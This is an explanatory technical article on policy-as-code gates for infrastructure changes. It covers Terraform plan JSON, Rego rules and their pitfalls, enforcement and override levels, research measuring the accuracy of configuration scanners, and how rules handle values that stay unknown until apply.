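# Automated policy-as-code gates on infrastructure and software changes

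## What a policy gate is and how it reads a proposed change

A policy gate is a pipeline step that checks a proposed change to infrastructure or software against rules and can block the change before it takes effect. An organisation writes these rules as programs, keeps them under version control and runs them through a policy engine, a practice called policy as code. Typical rules require every server to have a label naming its environment or forbid databases from accepting connections from the whole internet.

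Most of the gates described here depend on infrastructure as code, the practice of declaring in files which servers, networks, databases and permissions should exist and having a tool create or alter them. Because the change is first written in a file, a program can check it before it reaches the live system, whereas a change made through a cloud company's web console takes effect at once. How much protection the check gives depends on what information is available to the program and who is allowed to overrule the result.

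### From file to plan to apply

Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is one of the best-known infrastructure-as-code tools. The following lines, from the tutorial Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, declare a server on Amazon's cloud:

```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  instance_type = "t2.micro"
  ami           = "ami-09b4b74c"
}
```

The block describes one resource, Terraform's word for a single managed object. Its type is `aws_instance` (a rented server), its name is `web`, and the two inner lines set its size and the disk image it boots from. Terraform connects to Amazon through a provider, a plug-in for the programming interface of one cloud or service. Thousands of providers exist, according to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*. Terraform also records the real objects it manages in a state file, so that on later runs it can match `web` in the text to a particular machine.

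The command `terraform plan` works out what would have to change, without changing anything. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes how Terraform evaluates the files to get the desired state, uses the state file to find the corresponding real objects, checks their current condition through the provider, and lists the differences. On the first run for this file, the plan has one entry, the creation of `aws_instance.web`. The command `terraform apply` then carries out the plan.

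Because the files describe an end state, not steps, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. If the engineer deletes those four lines, the next plan will destroy the server. Changing only the value of `ami` will also destroy the server and build a new one, because the Amazon provider replaces a server when its image changes. A colleague reviewing the edited file would see only one changed string, which is the main reason to run rules on the plan as well as on the file.

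By default, `terraform apply` computes a new plan just before it makes changes. If a pipeline checks one plan and then runs `apply` without that plan, it may make slightly different changes from the ones it checked, because the files or the live system may have changed in the meantime. The pipeline can avoid this by saving the plan to a file, running the rules on that file, and passing the same file to `apply`.

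### The parts of the plan that rules read

Terraform saves a plan in a binary format, and the command `terraform show -json` converts it to JSON, a text format of nested names and values. The entry for the server, cut down to the fields that matter here, looks like this:

```
{
  "address": "aws_instance.web",
  "type": "aws_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["create"],
    "before": null,
    "after": { "instance_type": "t2.micro", "tags": null },
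    "after_unknown": { "id": true, "private_ip": true }
  }
}
```

Terraform lists entries like this one under `resource_changes`. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* defines the fields. `actions` holds the planned operations, `before` holds the object's current attributes, and `after` holds the planned ones. `after_unknown` marks attributes, such as the server's network address, that will have no value until the change is applied.

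| What happens to the resource | `actions` | `before` | `after` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | `["create"]` | empty | planned values |
| Update in place | `["update"]` | present values | planned values |
| Deletion | `["delete"]` | present values | empty |
| Replacement | `["delete", "create"]` or `["create", "delete"]` | present values | planned values |
| Nothing | `["no-op"]` | present values | the same values |

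Replacement has two forms because Terraform can either delete the old object first or create the new one first. HashiCorp represents it as a pair of actions so that a rule can catch every change that deletes an object by checking whether the list contains "delete". A rule that checks whether `actions` equals `["delete"]` will let the replacement of a production database through.

`resource_changes` covers every resource in the configuration, including those that Terraform will leave alone (the "no-op" row), so a rule that ignores `actions` checks every resource each time, not just the ones being changed. The JSON can also contain passwords and keys. Companion fields mark which values are sensitive, and a gate that logs its input without checking those fields will leak secrets.

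### A rule, line by line

A gate uses an engine to evaluate one or more rules against an input (here the JSON plan) and produce a decision. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that uses the rule language Rego. It takes structured data and returns a decision, but leaves enforcement to the surrounding pipeline. The decision can be a yes or no, or any other structured data, such as a list of violations.

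Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, illustrate the idea with a company that wants an "Env" tag on every Amazon server, for auditing and for tracking costs. Tags are labels that the owner attaches to a resource. In current Rego syntax their rule comes out roughly as follows:

```
package ec2

deny contains msg if {
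  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_instance"
  not resource.change.after.tags.Env
  msg := sprintf("%v has no Env tag", [resource.address])
}
```

- `package ec2` gives the rule an address, so that the pipeline can ask OPA for `data.ec2.deny`.
- `deny contains msg if` builds a set of messages. Each way of satisfying all the lines between the braces adds one message, and if there is no such way the set stays empty.
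- `some resource in input.resource_changes` makes OPA try the remaining lines on each entry of the list in turn.
- `resource.type == "aws_instance"` discards everything that is not a server.
- `not resource.change.after.tags.Env` holds when the tag is missing. OPA follows the path from `after` to `tags` to `Env`; where the path leads nowhere the result is "undefined", and `not` turns undefined into a success. Checking for absent fields in this way is among the most important uses of the keyword, according to Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples*.
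- The last line composes the message and puts the server's address in it.

In the tutorial's plan, `tags` is null, so the path to `Env` is undefined, `not` succeeds, and the set contains one message, "aws_instance.web has no Env tag". If the engineer adds `tags = { Env = "test" }` to the file and plans again, the set is empty.

The rule has several effects that its author may not have wanted. On a deletion `after` is empty, so the tag lookup fails again and the rule blocks the removal of any server, tagged or not. Adding the line `resource.change.actions != ["delete"]` fixes this. The rule also checks "no-op" entries, so an old untagged server will block an engineer who is only editing a network setting in the same configuration, which some organisations would welcome and others would find maddening. Finally, the rule checks only whether the tag has a value, so "Env" set to an empty string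 passes.

A rule also has to use the right input path for the system where it runs. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service for running Terraform in teams, wraps the plan in a larger document before passing it to OPA, which puts the list at `input.plan.resource_changes`. The rule above reads `input.resource_changes`, which is missing from that document, so it produces an empty set. The service treats an empty set as a pass, so every server gets through, tagged or not, without an error.

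Other mistakes are easier to notice because they produce an error. Foalem and colleagues print their rule in an older form of Rego, beginning `deny[msg]`, without the words `contains` and `if`. OPA has rejected that form since version 1.0, and HashiCorp's *OPA Policy Evaluations Fail With Errors* reproduces the resulting error messages. A team that sees one knows within minutes that its gate is broken.

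In a home-made pipeline, the policy's messages usually stop a change through the exit code, the number a command returns when it finishes, because pipelines treat any number other than zero as failure. With the `--fail-defined` option, OPA's `eval` command returns a non-zero code when the query has a result. The query has to be `data.ec2.deny[x]`, which has a result only when the set has a member. Plain `data.ec2.deny` would fail every change because it always has a result, even if that result is an empty set.

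### Advisory rules, mandatory rules and exceptions

HCP Terraform offers finer control than stop or go. It accepts rules in three frameworks: OPA; Sentinel, HashiCorp's own earlier policy language; and Terraform policy, a newer framework that uses the same language as Terraform's configuration files. Each rule has an enforcement level, which HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* sets out:

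| Framework | A failure only produces a notice | A failure stops the run, but a person with permission may override it | A failure stops the run until someone fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform policy | Advisory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |
| Sentinel | Advisory | Soft mandatory | Hard mandatory |
| OPA | Advisory | Mandatory | (no such level) |

The word "mandatory" means different things in different frameworks. Any user with permission to manage overrides can override an OPA rule, even at its strictest level. Even Sentinel's "hard mandatory" level doesn't always prevent overrides, because administrators group rules into policy sets, and a set has an option that allows overrides of every rule in it, whatever the rule's own level. To find out whether a rule can really block a change, an auditor has to check the rule, the settings of its set and the list of people with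 override rights.

That list can be long. According to HashiCorp's *Changelog* (2026), organisation owners have been able since 14 May 2026 to let particular teams override failed soft-mandatory rules on the projects those teams manage. The teams then don't have to wait for a central security group, but they can also end up approving their own failed changes.

An override lets a single run proceed after someone has seen it fail a policy, whereas a waiver is a standing exception granted in advance, so the failure no longer appears. In HCP Terraform, an administrator can exclude a project or workspace from a policy set. A Rego author can add a list of exempt addresses to the rule, and the scanner Checkov accepts a comment in the source file that disables a named check for one resource. Waivers written in files at least leave a record in version control, with a name and a date.

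### Where in the process rules can run

The plan is one of several points where a gate can run. Running a rule earlier makes problems easier to correct but gives the rule less information to check.

| Point | What the rule examines | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | Configuration as the engineer wrote it | Checkov, Trivy, KICS |
| Terraform's setup | Origin and version of plug-ins and modules | Terraform policy |
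| Plan | The computed list of changes | OPA, Sentinel, Terraform policy |
| The platform's own interface | Each request to create or alter an object | Kyverno, Gatekeeper |
| After deployment | What is actually running | Terraform policy, Cloud Custodian, AWS Config |

Checkov, Trivy and KICS are static scanners, which check configuration files against many built-in rules without deploying anything or needing access to the cloud account. An engineer can run one on a laptop before showing anyone the change. However, a file often refers to values defined elsewhere. If the server's block reads `tags = var.common_tags`, a scanner has to find the variable's value to check whether "Env" is among the tags. Terraform has normally filled in that value by the time it produces a plan, and all three scanners can also read a plan in JSON format.

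HCP Terraform's three policy frameworks do much the same job at the plan stage but differ in when else they can run. Sentinel and OPA start only after Terraform has finished planning, according to HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks*. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* describes two further stages for the third framework, also called Terraform policy. During setup, it can refuse a provider or module (a reusable package of configuration) before Terraform downloads it. After the apply, it can check values that did not exist earlier, but by then it can only notify people of a violation. HashiCorp released a beta of the framework on 16 July 2026 and the general version on 27 October. In *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*, IBM's announcement of that release, Chen (2026) presents the framework as part of the groundwork for letting AI agents operate infrastructure.

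Kyverno and Gatekeeper work within Kubernetes, a system that runs containers (programs bundled with everything they need) across many machines. They check requests to change the cluster at the interface that receives them, so they also catch requests that never went through a pipeline. Kyverno's rules are written in YAML, the format Kubernetes users already write, while Gatekeeper contains OPA and uses Rego. Cloud Custodian and AWS Config can examine resources that already exist.

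Ordinary software changes pass through the same kind of gate, though few programmers call it that. Code-hosting services let a team block merges into the main branch until a second person has approved the change and the automated tests have passed. Dependency checks compare a program's outside libraries with lists of known flaws or forbidden licences. Container-image checks examine the image itself or its source. OPA's documentation gives permitted image sources as an example of what a rule can govern. Suppose a proposed change replaces the image `registry.example.com/python:3.12` with `docker.io/someone/python:latest`, and a rule requires every image name to begin with `registry.example.com/`. The engine takes the deployment file, converted to JSON, as input and compares each image name with the required prefix. The new name doesn't match, so the pipeline blocks the merge. An outdated image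 from the right registry would pass, so teams often add a scanner such as Trivy, which unpacks the image and looks up the versions of the software in it.

### Who uses policy as code

The broadest evidence on adoption comes from the same study by Foalem and colleagues, published in January 2026, which they describe as the first at large scale. In March 2025 they searched Google for policy-as-code tools and collected 28 from the first 100 results. They kept nine, dropping general tools such as Terraform whose main purpose is something else. They then searched GitHub for files typical of each tool, such as those ending in `.rego` or `.sentinel`, and found 6,010 repositories, or 5,942 without duplicates. Of these, they kept the 399 that had at least five stars or forks and recent activity.

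OPA is the most used tool, but its lead is much larger when counted by policy files than by repositories. It accounts for 62% of all the policy files, compared with 16% for Kyverno and 7% for Gatekeeper. OPA appears in 29% of the repositories, Kyverno in 21%, Pulumi (an infrastructure-as-code tool with its own policy component) in 20%, Cloud Custodian and Gatekeeper in 16% each, and Sentinel in 5%. About 85% of the repositories use only one of the nine tools.

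The researchers sampled 373 of the 12,152 files to learn what the rules are for. A language model proposed a category for each file, and the researchers reviewed the proposals. For most of the sample, two of them judged independently and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Security policies, including those on access rights, network rules and password handling, made up 65.4% of the policies. Another 21.3% dealt with compliance with internal or external standards, including tagging standards, so the "Env" rule would fall there. Rules to limit spending were the rarest.

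These figures reveal little about private companies, as the paper itself cautions. The sample contains only public repositories, of which 37% are tutorials, workshops and demonstrations, and 32% are libraries and tools for other people to build on. Only 17% are projects that run infrastructure, where one would expect to find working gates. A bank presumably keeps the rules for its own servers in a private repository that no GitHub search can reach. This gap probably distorts the figure for Sentinel most, because companies use it mainly inside HashiCorp's commercial products, so its true share could be far from 5%. The nine tools also include none of the three static scanners, and a company that runs Checkov with its built-in rules need not write any policy files for a researcher to count.

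## What rules about a single resource catch, and how accurately

The rule that every server needs an "Env" tag is reliable because a gate can check it using only that server's own fields. Many security requirements can be checked the same way, but others that sound almost identical depend on facts that no field contains.

| Requirement that the fields settle | Where the answer is | Similar requirement that they do not settle |
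|---|---|---|
| The disk has encryption switched on | `encrypted` on the disk | Only the right people can use the key |
| Nobody on the internet can reach the remote-login port | Port and address range in the firewall rule | Only machines with a reason to connect can do so |
| The database sits in a permitted region | `location` on the database | No copy of the data leaves the region |
| No role allows every action | A `*` in the role's list of actions | The role allows no more than the job needs |

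For the last row, a rule can confirm that a backup program's role includes permission to delete stored files, but not whether the program ever needs to delete anything, because that depends on the program's code. A gate that forbids `*` will therefore pass a role with forty permissions even if it needs only three.

*Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the easy case, adapted from a real project. A security group (a set of firewall rules on Amazon's cloud) named `lb` admits traffic on port 80 from `0.0.0.0/0`, meaning every address on the internet. Checkov compares the port and the address range with fixed values and reports a failure. The port is certainly open. But if the group belongs to the load balancer of a public website, as its name suggests, port 80 probably has to be open, and the team will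 want an exception. Teams would dispute a rule about port 22, the usual port for remote login, less often.

A missing field is harder to judge than a wrong one, because its meaning depends on the cloud provider's default. Verdet and colleagues point out that Google encrypts most stored data even when the Terraform file has no encryption setting. Amazon has changed its storage bucket defaults to include some protections, so a rule that fails every bucket without an explicit setting may keep failing buckets that are now safe. A single-resource rule also cannot check a value that is missing from the plan, and some values do not exist until the apply. It misses dangers that arise only from several resources together.

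### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score a scanner with two numbers:

- precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts
- recall = correct alerts ÷ all real faults

*IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) uses a set of 80 files for Puppet, a tool that configures software on machines, in which human raters had marked 65 faults. The published rates imply that GLITCH, an older rule-based scanner, raised 146 alerts on these files, of which 61 were correct. Its precision was 61/146, or 42%, and its recall was 61/65, or 94%. In a gate, the 85 false alarms could each hold up a harmless change, and the 4 missed faults would go live.

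*GLITCH* (Saavedra and Ferreira, 2022) reports an average precision of 68% for the same tool on the same set. Saavedra and Ferreira averaged over types of fault, so a type with five alerts counts as much as one with sixty, and they treated "no fault" as a type. Mei and Fu pooled the alerts and left clean files out of the score. Their pooled figure is closer to what someone would find when reading the alerts one by one.

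A gate passes or blocks each change as a whole, so the number of clean files it stops also matters. GLITCH raised an alert on about 15 of the 52 files without faults in Saavedra and Ferreira's Puppet set.

### Why scanners raise false alarms and miss faults

Many rules match text. GLITCH reports a hard-coded secret when a setting's name contains a word such as "pass", "secret" or "user" and its value is not a variable. Mei and Fu show how this goes wrong on the following line:

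```
$db_user = pick($ironic_hash['db_user'], 'ironic')
```

The line reads a database user name from a settings store and defaults to "ironic" if there is none. The rule matches because the setting's name contains "user" and the default is literal text, but "ironic" is only a harmless default account name.

Text matching also misses faults that its word lists leave out. Some files for Chef, another configuration tool, ran the command `mysql -uroot`, which logs in to a database as its administrator. Saavedra and Ferreira's raters marked this as a fault, but the rule for administrator access checks only settings that name a user, and it caught 41% of such faults in the Chef files. In another set, GLITCH missed an unchecked download because the address ended in `.yml`, which was not on its list of file extensions.

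A scanner may also misread the language. *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management* (Rahman and Parnin, 2022) found that an earlier scanner, SLIC, read `db_admin_password=undef` as setting the password to the word "undef". In Puppet, `undef` means no value.

Variables cause a different problem, because the value may be somewhere else. Verdet and colleagues give this line from a Terraform file:

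```
protocol = each.key == "443" ? "HTTPS" : "HTTP"
```

The connection uses encrypted HTTPS if the key is 443 and unencrypted HTTP otherwise, but the keys come from a list defined outside that line. Without the list, a scanner has to pass or fail the setting by default. This is common with modules, where the author writes `encrypted = var.encrypted` once and ten teams each supply their own value. To check the setting, a scanner has to read both the module, which defines the disk, and the team's file, which sets the value.

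Even a known value may never reach a resource. Rahman and Parnin compare two Puppet files that use SHA1, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. One file writes the result into a password file for a web server, while the other computes it and never uses it. A text match flags both files. One value can also reach more than one resource. In another of their examples, a variable set to `0.0.0.0`, meaning "accept connections from anywhere", passes through two if-else blocks and ends up in two load-balancer services.

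Finally, a scanner may fail to read a file. *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark that grades AI-written configuration with Checkov, Trivy and KICS, warns that scanner output degrades silently when a file does not parse. A pipeline that only counts findings could then treat a broken file as clean.

### Measurements from 2022 to 2026

Before GLITCH, SLIC scanned Puppet files, and its sister tool, SLAC, scanned Chef and Ansible (a third configuration tool). GLITCH translates all three languages into one common structure and applies the same nine rules to it. To test it, Saavedra and Ferreira had three raters mark faults in each of three sets, 241 files in total, and kept the 214 faults on which at least two raters agreed. Compared with the earlier tools, GLITCH raised average precision from 67% to 77% on Ansible, from 49% to 77% on Chef and from 60% to 68% on Puppet, and raised recall by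 8 to 26 percentage points. Recall in ordinary use is probably lower, because they chose the Chef and Puppet files partly by what the scanners reported in them, which made faults that no scanner checks for less likely to enter the test.

The averages hide large differences in accuracy between rules. GLITCH found all 14 cases of a service open to every address, with no false alarms. Its precision for hard-coded secrets was 42% on Ansible, 20% on Chef and 14% on Puppet. On the Puppet files, those rates imply that this rule produced roughly 55 of the 85 false alarms.

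Rahman and Parnin's tool, TaintPup, reduces false alarms by tracing values through the code and reporting a weakness only if it reaches a resource. A software engineer spent 745 hours labelling 17,629 Puppet files and found 4,906 weaknesses. Across five groups of repositories, TaintPup's average precision was between 85% and 95%, compared with 26% to 57% for SLIC. Both tools had 100% recall.

The size of that gap and the perfect recall both need discounting because the labels favour TaintPup. The labeller counted a weakness only if a resource used it, which is the same condition TaintPup applies. Some of SLIC's "false" alarms are real weaknesses in code that nothing uses yet.

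SLIC's measured accuracy depends heavily on the labels used to judge it. Its makers, who include Rahman and Parnin, first reported a precision of 99%. Later researchers measured 72%, and Mei and Fu's pooled precision on their Puppet set is 28%, with a recall of 51%. The open-address rule was perfect in GLITCH's 14 cases, but SLIC's version had a precision of only 20% to 62% on Rahman and Parnin's larger collection.

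IntelliSA, published in January 2026, keeps GLITCH's rules and adds a learned filter. Mei and Fu had a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether GLITCH's alerts on other files were right. They then trained a much smaller model, which a team can run on its own machines, to imitate those judgements. The small model reads each flagged line and discards the alert if it looks false. It handles only the four types of fault on which GLITCH's precision was weakest, hard-coded secrets among them. The table gives precision, then recall:

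| Method | Puppet | Ansible | Chef |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC or SLAC | 28%, 51% | 47%, 55% | 37%, 38% |
| GLITCH | 42%, 94% | 74%, 98% | 60%, 73% |
| Grok-4 with GLITCH's rules in its prompt | 72%, 78% | 83%, 91% | 67%, 63% |
| IntelliSA | 85%, 85% | 95%, 82% | 88%, 68% |

On the Puppet files, the filter cut the alerts from 146 to 65, of which 55 were correct. It removed 75 false alarms and 6 alerts about real faults. The loss was greatest for hard-coded secrets, where recall fell to 51%; GLITCH alone had caught about 26 of the 32. Such a filter also cannot recover faults that the rules never flagged. Grok-4 was the best of the three language models that Mei and Fu tried without a separate scanner, but all three date from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

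Scanners that companies use today also miss many faults. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 241 Kubernetes files, each with one deliberate fault in an otherwise secure configuration, and ran ten scanners on them with their default rules. KICS had the highest coverage, at 54.4%, compared with 53.2% for Trivy and 38% for Checkov. Since each fault is plain and isolated, the scanners probably missed most of them because they had no default rule for them. Teams can fill these gaps by adding their own rules.

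The trade-off between precision and recall also appears in scanners for GitHub Actions, the service many software projects use to build and test their code. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), zizmor had 23% precision and 59% recall, while poutine had 57% precision and 11% recall. A narrower tool, frizbee, looks for outside components that a project has not pinned to a fixed version. One line of the workflow file is normally enough to check this, and frizbee found 73% of the cases with no false alarms.

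### Which rules Terraform developers follow

Verdet and colleagues ran Checkov and Tfsec (a scanner from the makers of Trivy) on 812 public Terraform projects collected in 2022 and 2023. They used only checks that match a recommendation in a recognised security standard. The average project passed 69% of these Checkov checks for Amazon's cloud, 56% for Google's and 52% for Microsoft's Azure.

Developers on Amazon's cloud usually avoided all-powerful roles and passwords in the code, with pass rates above 80%. They did worst on encrypting stored data and keeping logs. Across the study, only about a quarter of the resources that store data had encryption configured. That figure understates real protection, because owners can encrypt data before uploading it. The researchers suggest that developers more readily adopt practices that take one line of code than those that take a new block. *Exploring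 Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that projects with more GitHub stars complied better, but the 2025 version found no significant correlation.

Compliance rates also depend on the scanner. For outdated features on Amazon's cloud, Checkov reported a pass rate of 10% and Tfsec 71%, because the two tools check different things in that category. Where both had a check for the same policy, they disagreed on 326 of 3,026 results. The researchers examined 97 of the disagreements by hand and found that Checkov was right in about four out of five. That share is not Checkov's overall accuracy, since both tools can be wrong when they agree.

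### Faults that are not security settings

Security settings account for a small part of what goes wrong in infrastructure code. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, read 3,364 commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a defect, from 285 open-source projects. They sorted the defects by hand:

| Type of defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 933 |
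| Configuration values | 895 |
| Dependencies | 613 |
| Cloud services | 407 |
| Documentation | 407 |
| Security | 158 |
| Logic | 50 |
| Different results when run again | 7 |

One of the configuration defects was a service port set to 8332 instead of 9650. Both are valid port numbers, so no general rule could catch the error. In another case, a server matched its specification but failed Amazon's health check because of an unusual processor limit. Ordinary tools catch most syntax errors before a policy gate runs, but people usually find a wrong port or address in testing or live use.

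The team then used an automatic classifier on a larger collection that included private code from the e-commerce company VTEX and the bank Nubank. Security defects appeared in 0.4% to 0.6% of infrastructure commits, compared with 10% to 12% for defects in configuration values. These figures cover only defects that somebody noticed and fixed. A wrong port stops a service, so somebody soon fixes it, but an unencrypted disk still works and can stay unencrypted for years. That would explain why security fixes are so rare when Verdet and colleagues found so many failing checks, and it is a good reason to check for security defects automatically.

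### How false alarms lead teams to suppress rules

A modest false-alarm rate per file becomes a large one for a change that touches several files. GLITCH flagged about 29% of the clean Puppet files in its test. If that rate held independently for every file, a harmless change to five files would pass the gate only about 18% of the time. At IntelliSA's rate of about 5%, it would pass 77% of the time. The test files were not a random sample, so the figures for any one company will differ.

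An engineer whose change is blocked can fix the code, silence the check with a comment, or ask for the rule to be removed. Removing GLITCH's rule for hard-coded secrets would cut the Puppet alerts from 146 to about 82 and raise precision from 42% to about 63%. It would also let through the nine real secrets the rule caught.

Rahman and Parnin cite earlier research in which false alarms deterred developers from adopting scanners or acting on their findings. The closest evidence on why developers silence warnings comes from *Quieting the Static* (2023), which studied Java programs checked with FindBugs and SpotBugs. It classed most of the developers' reasons as "unactionable", meaning they saw nothing useful to do about the warning. Many of the silencing comments were in test code, where the checkers' assumptions often do not hold. The study recommends configuring the tool to skip such code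 instead of silencing warnings one at a time. Infrastructure teams may behave differently, though they have a stronger motive to silence a gate that blocks their work than a mere warning.

A team can reduce the pressure by running a new rule as advisory first, counting how many of its alerts are correct, and making it mandatory only if most of them are. A rule for hard-coded secrets might never qualify, and then a real password in the code would produce a notice for somebody to read but would not block the change.

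## Values unknown until the change is applied

A rule that checks a field works only if the plan contains a value for that field. When Terraform plans a new resource, many of the values do not exist yet. In the sample plan from Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial, the entry for the server `aws_instance.web` gives 14 fields, nine of them null, and marks another 28 as unknown. The unknown fields include some that security rules often check: the server's firewall groups, its subnet (the part of the network it will join), its main disk, and whether it will have a public internet address.

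### Why a plan has gaps

HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, which sets out the requirements for Terraform providers, gives two reasons a value can be unknown before the apply. The cloud service assigns some values during the apply, such as a new server's identifier. Other values come from a resource that does not exist yet. If a firewall rule contains `aws_instance.web.private_ip`, Terraform cannot fill in that address until the server is running.

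The first cause also affects fields other than identifiers. Many fields are optional, and if the engineer leaves one for the provider to set, the plan may show it as unknown.

Unknown values also make other values unknown. HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains that adding a known value to an unknown one gives an unknown result, and that an unknown value passed into a module stays unknown inside it. If Terraform needs an unknown value to look up an existing object, it postpones the lookup until the apply, so everything the lookup would return is unknown until then.

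One unknown value can therefore hide known values as well. A thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Count depending on resources when it is clearly not null*, describes how this happens with AWS access policies. The whole policy is a single string, and Terraform can't represent a string that is only partly known. Suppose a policy allows every action (`*`) on a storage bucket that the same plan creates. The bucket's identifier is unknown, so the entire policy is unknown, and a rule that searches it for `*` can't find it. Another thread, *JSON plan output data missing?*, shows a disk with nine unknown fields, including `encrypted`, which the JSON reduces to `"ebs_block_device": true`.

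Terraform needs the number of copies of a resource to draw up the plan, so that number cannot be unknown. If a value is known in the plan, the provider must deliver it unchanged or return an error, although HashiCorp exempts providers built on its original development kit from some of the error messages. A resource has the most unknown values when it is new, because later plans can take most values from the state file.

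### Unknown, null, absent and false

Null means that a field has no value. Unknown means that Terraform cannot yet give the value, which may itself turn out to be null. The JSON plan represents these cases differently:

| Condition of the field | In `after` | In `after_unknown` | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | `false` | nothing | `associate_public_ip_address` on the tutorial's launch configuration (a template for servers) |
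| Null | `null` | nothing | `tags` on the tutorial's server |
| Unknown | nothing | `true` | `associate_public_ip_address` on the tutorial's server |
| Absent | nothing | nothing | `public_adress`, a misspelling that matches no field |

A rule that reads only `after` cannot tell an unknown field from a misspelt one. The problem is worse in `planned_values`, another part of the JSON, where HashiCorp warns that unknown values are either missing or null, so they look the same as values nobody set.

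The `after_unknown` field can contain values other than `true`. For the tutorial's server, it holds an empty list under `credit_specification`, although that field is known. In Rego, a bare reference to an empty list succeeds, so a rule that only tests whether a field exists in `after_unknown` would treat `credit_specification` as unknown. The rule should instead test whether the field's value in `after_unknown` is `true`.

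### One unknown, two opposite mistakes

Suppose a company forbids servers with public addresses, and its security team writes this rule:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_instance"
  resource.change.after.associate_public_ip_address == true
  msg := sprintf("%v would get a public address", [resource.address])
}
```

OPA finds the server in the tutorial's plan, but `associate_public_ip_address` is missing from `after`. This makes the comparison undefined, so OPA adds no message and the gate passes the server.

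The server will probably still get a public address. The engineer's file names no subnet, so Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts the server in the account's default subnet. According to AWS, servers launched there get a public address unless somebody has changed the subnet's settings. Once the server exists, the state file records the value as true. The next plan lists the server with a known public address, so the rule blocks that plan, even if it belongs to a colleague who was changing something else.

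Replacing `== true` with `!= false` doesn't help. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* specifies that any comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined, including `!=`. Only `not` changes the outcome. In the table, `address` stands for the full path to the field:

| Line in the rule | Field is true | Field is false | Field is null | Field is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `address == true` | blocks | passes | passes | passes |
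| `address != false` | blocks | passes | blocks | passes |
| `not address == false` | blocks | passes | blocks | blocks |

The last line works only if it includes the full path to the field. If the policy author first assigns the field to a variable with `:=`, the assignment is undefined, so OPA stops evaluating the rule and the unknown value passes again.

The "Env" tag rule has the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer writes `tags = { Env = random_pet.env.id }`, where `random_pet` is a resource that generates a name during the apply. The server will have an "Env" tag, but its value is missing from `after`. The rule blocks any change where it finds no tag, so it blocks this one and wrongly reports "aws_instance.web has no Env tag".

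The effect of an unknown value therefore depends on how the rule is written. A rule that blocks only on evidence of a fault will miss a fault in that value, while one that blocks unless there is evidence of safety will also stop changes that would have been fine. The two rules can give the same result for every known value, so tests that use only complete plans won't reveal the difference. The documentation for the Rego plug-in of TFLint, a checker for Terraform source files, warns that even its sample rule, which requires bucket names to begin with "example-com-", cannot be enforced in every case.

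### A third truth value

The accurate answer for the tutorial's server is "unknown", rather than "public" or "not public". Logicians have long had tables for combining true, false and unknown values. Smith, in *Many-Valued Logics*, attributes the most relevant set to Kleene, who published it in 1952. An entry can be worked out by replacing the unknown with true and then with false. If the result is the same both times, the unknown doesn't matter.

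| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The order of A and B makes no difference, and "not unknown" is unknown.

With these tables, a gate can settle some changes even when some values are unknown. For example, a rule might forbid public addresses on production servers. A server breaks this rule if its "Env" tag is "prod" and its address is public. If the tag is "test", the first condition is false, so the server complies whatever address it gets. If the tag is "prod" and the address is unknown, the result is unknown, and the gate has to handle that case.

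Policy languages only approximate Kleene's tables. In Rego, `not` turns an undefined value into a success, whereas Kleene's tables would keep it unknown. Sentinel is closer. *Language*, a page in HashiCorp's Sentinel documentation, gives a similar table for a value called undefined, except that `undefined and false` is undefined, while `false and undefined` is false. A policy whose final result is undefined fails. A test server with an unknown address therefore fails the production rule if the rule checks the address before the tag, but passes if it checks the tag first. Sentinel does at least let HCP Terraform detect that an undefined value caused the failure.

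In Rego, the author can add the third answer by hand. The `deny` rule above stays as it is, and a second rule collects the undecided cases:

```
undecided contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_instance"
  resource.change.after_unknown.associate_public_ip_address == true
  msg := sprintf("%v may get a public address", [resource.address])
}
```

For the tutorial's plan, `deny` is empty and `undecided` contains one message. The pipeline can block a change if `deny` contains any messages and send those in `undecided` to a person for review.

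Correcting the tag rule takes slightly more work, because either the "Env" value or the whole set of tags may be unknown:

```
env_unknown(resource) if resource.change.after_unknown.tags == true
env_unknown(resource) if resource.change.after_unknown.tags.Env == true
```

With the line `not env_unknown(resource)` added, the tag rule blocks only when the tag is really missing.

### Settling the question before the apply

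The simplest policy is to block whenever the field is unknown. If the engineer could have set the field in the file, this amounts to requiring a fixed value. The engineer adds `associate_public_ip_address = false`, the next plan contains a known `false`, and the provider has to use that value. Every server then needs an extra line, and shared modules must let their users set the field, but this is probably the best remedy where it is available.

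A gate can't block on values that only the cloud can supply, because blocking on an unknown `id` would stop every new server. If the unknown value comes from another new resource, a team can split the change in two, for example by creating the network in one run and the servers in the next. The second plan then has the network's real values, but the team has to run and approve two changes.

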